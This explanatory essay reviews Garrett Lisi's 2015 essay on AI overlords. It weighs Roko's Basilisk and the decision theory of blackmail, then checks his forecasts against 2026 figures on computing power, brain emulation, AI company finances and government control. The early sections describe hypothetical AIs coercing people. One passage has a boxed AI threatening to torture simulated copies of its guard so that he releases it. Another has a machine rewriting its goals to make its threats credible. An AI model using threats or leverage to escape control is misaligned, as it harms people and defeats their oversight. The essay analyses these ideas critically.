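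A machine might instead rewrite its own goals so that it wanted to carry out threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of two parties dividing $100. If one would truly hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably offer at least that much. But a machine can rewrite its goals only after someone has built it. The change would help it with later threats, but could hasten the machine's creation only if people had accurately foreseen the change.

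People can also remove the incentive by refusing to yield, because a machine that expects everyone to ignore its threats gains nothing by being the kind that carries them out. Refusing only some of the time can be enough. Yudkowsky describes a bargaining game in which someone demands $6 when $5 would be fair, and both players get nothing if they disagree. He would agree slightly less than five times in six, so the person making the demand would average just under $5, less than the fair share.

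The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), objected to this way of thinking. If a blackmailer can ruin you and wants a single payment of $1, he argued, you should obviously pay, because it is too late to avoid being threatened. He suggested pride as another defence, since someone who would rather take the blackmailer down with them will refuse without an unusual decision theory. His objection is convincing when a government that already exists orders people to work for it, but the Basilisk's targets have received no threat and can still avoid rewarding one.

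Pride could also make a machine dangerous. A machine that enjoyed revenge would punish people without expecting any gain, so incentives would not deter it. But there is no particular reason to expect it to resent people who failed to build it, rather than people who competed with it or got in its way.

The general theory of blackmail is less settled than this case. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* points out that a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a conditional demand, so a rule against yielding to blackmail is hard to write. LessWrong acknowledges that nobody has formally defined a situation free of blackmail. The Basilisk can still fail without such a theory, because it requires people to know more about a future machine than they do.

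### Is this world already the punishment?

Lisi's last idea, that our world may be the torture, does not come from Roko, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. Stuart Armstrong had introduced a version of it in a February 2010 LessWrong post, "The AI in a box boxes you". In that kind of argument, a confined AI threatens to torture many simulated copies of its guard unless the guard lets it out, and adds that the guard may be one of the copies.

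Bostrom made the best-known case for the simulation hypothesis in 2003. He reasoned that either almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, or almost none of the survivors choose to do so, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Even if the last of these is true, the simulation need not be a punishment. Its makers might be studying history or entertaining themselves.

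Lisi's evidence that we are in a simulation is the effort now going into controlling an AI that does not yet exist. But people in an unsimulated world would also make that effort if they thought powerful AI was coming, so it is hardly evidence either way. If this world were built to torture people who failed to help build AI, they should be suffering more than the people who do build it, and there is no sign of that. People also suffered for thousands of years before anyone could have worked on AI, unless the simulation includes a false past.

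The idea also conflicts with Lisi's closing advice. If we are already being punished in a simulation, the machine exists outside our world, and nothing we do here can make it arrive earlier. Working on AI to please the overlords might still matter if the simulation were a test, with punishment to follow for those who failed, but Lisi describes a world in which the torture has already begun.

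## How have the essay's predictions fared?

As of December 2026, nearly twelve years after Lisi's essay appeared, events have tested six of its claims. Four are forecasts, and the other two, about academics and day-traders, describe what Lisi thought had already happened by 2015.

| What Lisi wrote | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers will keep getting more powerful | Right, though Moore's Law explains only part of the growth |
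| Brute-force simulation of a brain could produce superhuman intelligence | Undecided, and today's AI took another route |
| The first superhuman machines will be expensive and will have to earn money | Right so far about the expense, undecided about the earning |
| Companies are luring computer scientists out of academia | Right |
| Trading machines have put human day-traders out of business | Wrong |
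| Governments will probably operate the first superintelligent machines | Undecided, though companies are ahead |

### Computing power

Computing power has grown faster than Moore's Law, on which Lisi relied, would predict by itself. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Moore's Law, a doubling every two years, would give a factor of only 1.4 a year. According to Epoch AI, growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip.

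Moore's Law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and much of the recent growth in computing power comes from making more chips. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was only about 20% more powerful. Transistor density has fallen behind Moore's Law. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The B200, from 2024, has 208 billion, but on two pieces of about the same size, so each piece gained 30% in two years, compared with 100% under Moore's Law.

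Nobody knows how much computing a brain does. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match it, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be necessary. One H100 chip performs about 10^15. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the computing power of the Memphis data centre of that name at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or about 10^21 operations a second. On most estimates, computers have already overtaken the brain in raw power, which Lisi thought might happen before the middle of the century.

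### Simulating a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, would call the simulated brain in Lisi's forecast an emulation, because the computer has to reproduce the processes inside the brain as well as the resulting behaviour. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the real memory or report that there was none.

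Researchers are a long way from emulating a person. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest map of a brain's wiring, which covers a male fruit fly's 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, about 500,000 times as many. Recent work on young zebrafish has cost roughly $100 per neuron, and at that price a map of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to around $100 billion.

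Even a complete map would not be enough, because it would show which neurons connect but leave much of their behavior unknown. No method can yet record every signal from every neuron in any animal's brain. Large computer clusters have already run simulations approaching human scale, but only with much simplified biology. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. This is a problem for Lisi because brute force supplies computing power, while the field mainly lacks measurements.

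Lisi wrote "eventually", so the forecast could still come true. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that there was about a 50% chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064. The news site The Decoder reports that the start-up Eon Systems, which has built a fruit-fly model, plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. A faithful emulation of one person would at first be only as clever as that person. To become superhuman, it would have to run faster, work alongside copies of itself or be improved, and Lisi does not discuss how that would happen.

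Meanwhile, AI developers have made great progress without copying any particular brain. They train artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by biology, by adjusting billions of numbers until the network predicts text or completes tasks well. Lisi was partly right about brute force. The computing used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Developers still cannot fully explain how their models reach an answer. But they also needed new algorithms, including the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and most language models now use. The transformer was a large engineering advance, but it is debatable whether it was also a large advance in understanding intelligence, which Lisi thought unnecessary.

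### Expensive machines that have to earn money

The most capable AI systems do need enormous amounts of electricity. Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in September 2026, with computing hardware that could draw about 946 megawatts. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so New Carlisle can draw as much power as about 50 million brains.

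Such a site is also expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a typical cost of $38 billion to build a one-gigawatt data centre and $0.9 billion a year to run it. Lisi noticed that supercomputers' costs were not falling as fast as their computing power was rising, and this has continued. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months and their purchase price every thirteen. At those rates, a given amount of computing gets about a quarter cheaper each year, while the price of the leading machine almost doubles.

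Lisi seems to have imagined a single expensive machine that pays its own bills. In practice, a company spends heavily to train a model and then runs many copies of it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on leading models at the same time. Each copy therefore looks relatively cheap, as Joscha Bach expected intelligent machines to be, while the enterprise as a whole looks expensive, as Lisi expected.

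The companies are earning a great deal but spending more. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports Anthropic's results from its filing for a stock-market listing. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the revenue figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and the loss from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. OpenAI's expenses are approximately the sum of its revenue and its loss.

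| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17bn | $10bn |
| Operating expenses | $17.5bn | About $21bn |
| Operating loss | $567m | $10.9bn |

Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It blames the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, but also took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is thirteen years of revenue at the latest rate.

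So far, the machines can survive without covering their costs as long as investors believe they will cover them later, which is a looser constraint than the one Lisi described. OpenAI can lose more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in and keep operating while the money lasts. Investors presumably still want customers eventually, and competition for customers has helped buyers, as Lisi predicted. Price cuts that came with new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

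### Researchers leaving academia

Companies were already hiring prominent computer scientists away from universities when Lisi wrote the essay. Geoffrey Hinton had joined Google in 2013 while keeping a post in Toronto, and Andrew Ng had left Stanford for the Chinese company Baidu in 2014. Within months of its publication, Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

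AI researchers continued to move from academia to industry. Stanford University's AI Index found that industry and academia each took about 41% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2011. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. These figures cover only new graduates, but Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies were also hiring AI faculty at eight times the 2006 rate. Hardware probably contributed, as Lisi thought, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that universities and governments held a shrinking share of AI computing power.

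Lisi took the hiring of machine learning researchers as a sign that companies foresaw machines running the corporate world. A simpler explanation is that Google and Facebook could use machine learning straight away to improve search results, translation and advertising. They would have wanted the researchers even if they expected humans to run companies forever.

### The day-traders

Computers were already doing much of the market's trading when Lisi's essay appeared on Edge. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for roughly half of US share trading in the mid-2010s. Lisi credited the investment banks, but many of the leading trading systems belonged to specialist firms such as Virtu and Citadel Securities, and a 2010 US law limited banks' trading with their own money.

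The people who lost their jobs were mostly professionals. Goldman Sachs's US share-trading desk in New York had 600 traders in 2000 and two in 2017. But amateur day-traders multiplied. Robinhood opened its commission-free trading app to the public in March 2015, two months after Lisi's essay, and had more than 20 million funded accounts by mid-2021. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that individual investors' share of US trading rose from about 15% in 2019 to more than 20% in early 2021. In January 2021, many of them bought shares in the video-game retailer GameStop, causing huge losses at a hedge fund that had bet against it.

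Most day-traders lose money, but this is weak evidence for Lisi's claim, because individual traders also did badly before machines took over. In Taiwan between 1992 and 2006, fewer than 1% of day-traders could reliably make a profit after costs. Among Brazilians who took up day-trading in futures between 2013 and 2015 and kept at it for more than 300 days, 97% lost money. Computerised firms also have a reason to keep amateurs in the market, since Citadel Securities and its rivals pay brokers such as Robinhood for the chance to fill customers' orders.

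Lisi has kept trading. The description of an interview with him on Metacast's *An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything* (2024) presents him as living off stocks and trading since high school, though it does not call him a day-trader.

### Governments and the first superintelligence

Private companies built the strongest AI models known in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and China's main developers are companies too. The three largest data centres on Epoch AI's list all serve private AI companies. The list is incomplete, but a government project on that scale would be hard to hide, because Epoch AI finds sites through satellite images and permits as well as company announcements.

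The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to science, and the Department of Energy leads the work with its 17 national laboratories. The executive order, as quoted on Glenn Lockwood's website, provides for government computers "capable of supporting large-scale model training". This would let the government train its own large models, though the stated purpose is scientific research. Companies take part even in this government project, through a public-private consortium announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026).

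Politicians and executives have also discussed public ownership. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump spoke favourably in June 2026 of making the public partners in AI companies. A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their shares, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A stake that size would bring in money but little control, so it is closer to Scott Alexander's hope of shares for every citizen than to Lisi's Leviathan. Full public ownership was still only a demand at the end of October, when the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

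Lisi's forecast remains open because it concerns superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at nearly everything, and no one has built one. The best models outdo people at some kinds of mathematics, but AI agents have failed at running small shops. If a company comes close to building a superintelligence, a government might buy it, seize it or place it under military direction before anyone else could use it. Lisi's prediction would then come true even though companies had done most of the work. The United States built the first atomic bombs under government control, with private contractors running many of the plants. Companies' current lead makes it less likely that a government will build the first superintelligence from scratch, but it is weaker evidence about who will operate it.

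### What Lisi has said since 2015

Lisi's clearest recent remarks on AI appeared on 2 October 2026 in *I Paid the Clanker*, published by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which supports physics research. ("Clanker" is a slang insult for a robot.) In 2007 he had offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors (a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse) in his online physics notes. Nobody took up the offer, and he forgot about it. Then an AI agent acting for a man called Arkadiy emailed him to report six errors.

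Lisi asked his followers on X whether to pay or to disqualify the agent, either for not being a person or because the errors had entered the notes many years after the contest. He paid. When FQxI suggested a rematch between humans and machines, he replied that "the time for humans to be competitive in mathematical fact checking has passed", as it had for chess and Go. He thought anyone could now ask a leading model to find mistakes in almost any large human work. He proposed a prize in theoretical physics instead, and his first choice of question was why the fundamental particles of matter come in three generations.

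These remarks are about what AI can do, so they leave open whether Lisi still expects machine-run companies to benefit people or still fears a superintelligent government. AI does not appear in the description of his 2024 interview or in the list of topics for his long conversation on the podcast Theories of Everything. He may have addressed the question elsewhere, perhaps on X or Facebook, but there is no known public statement in which he renews or withdraws his welcome to the overlords.
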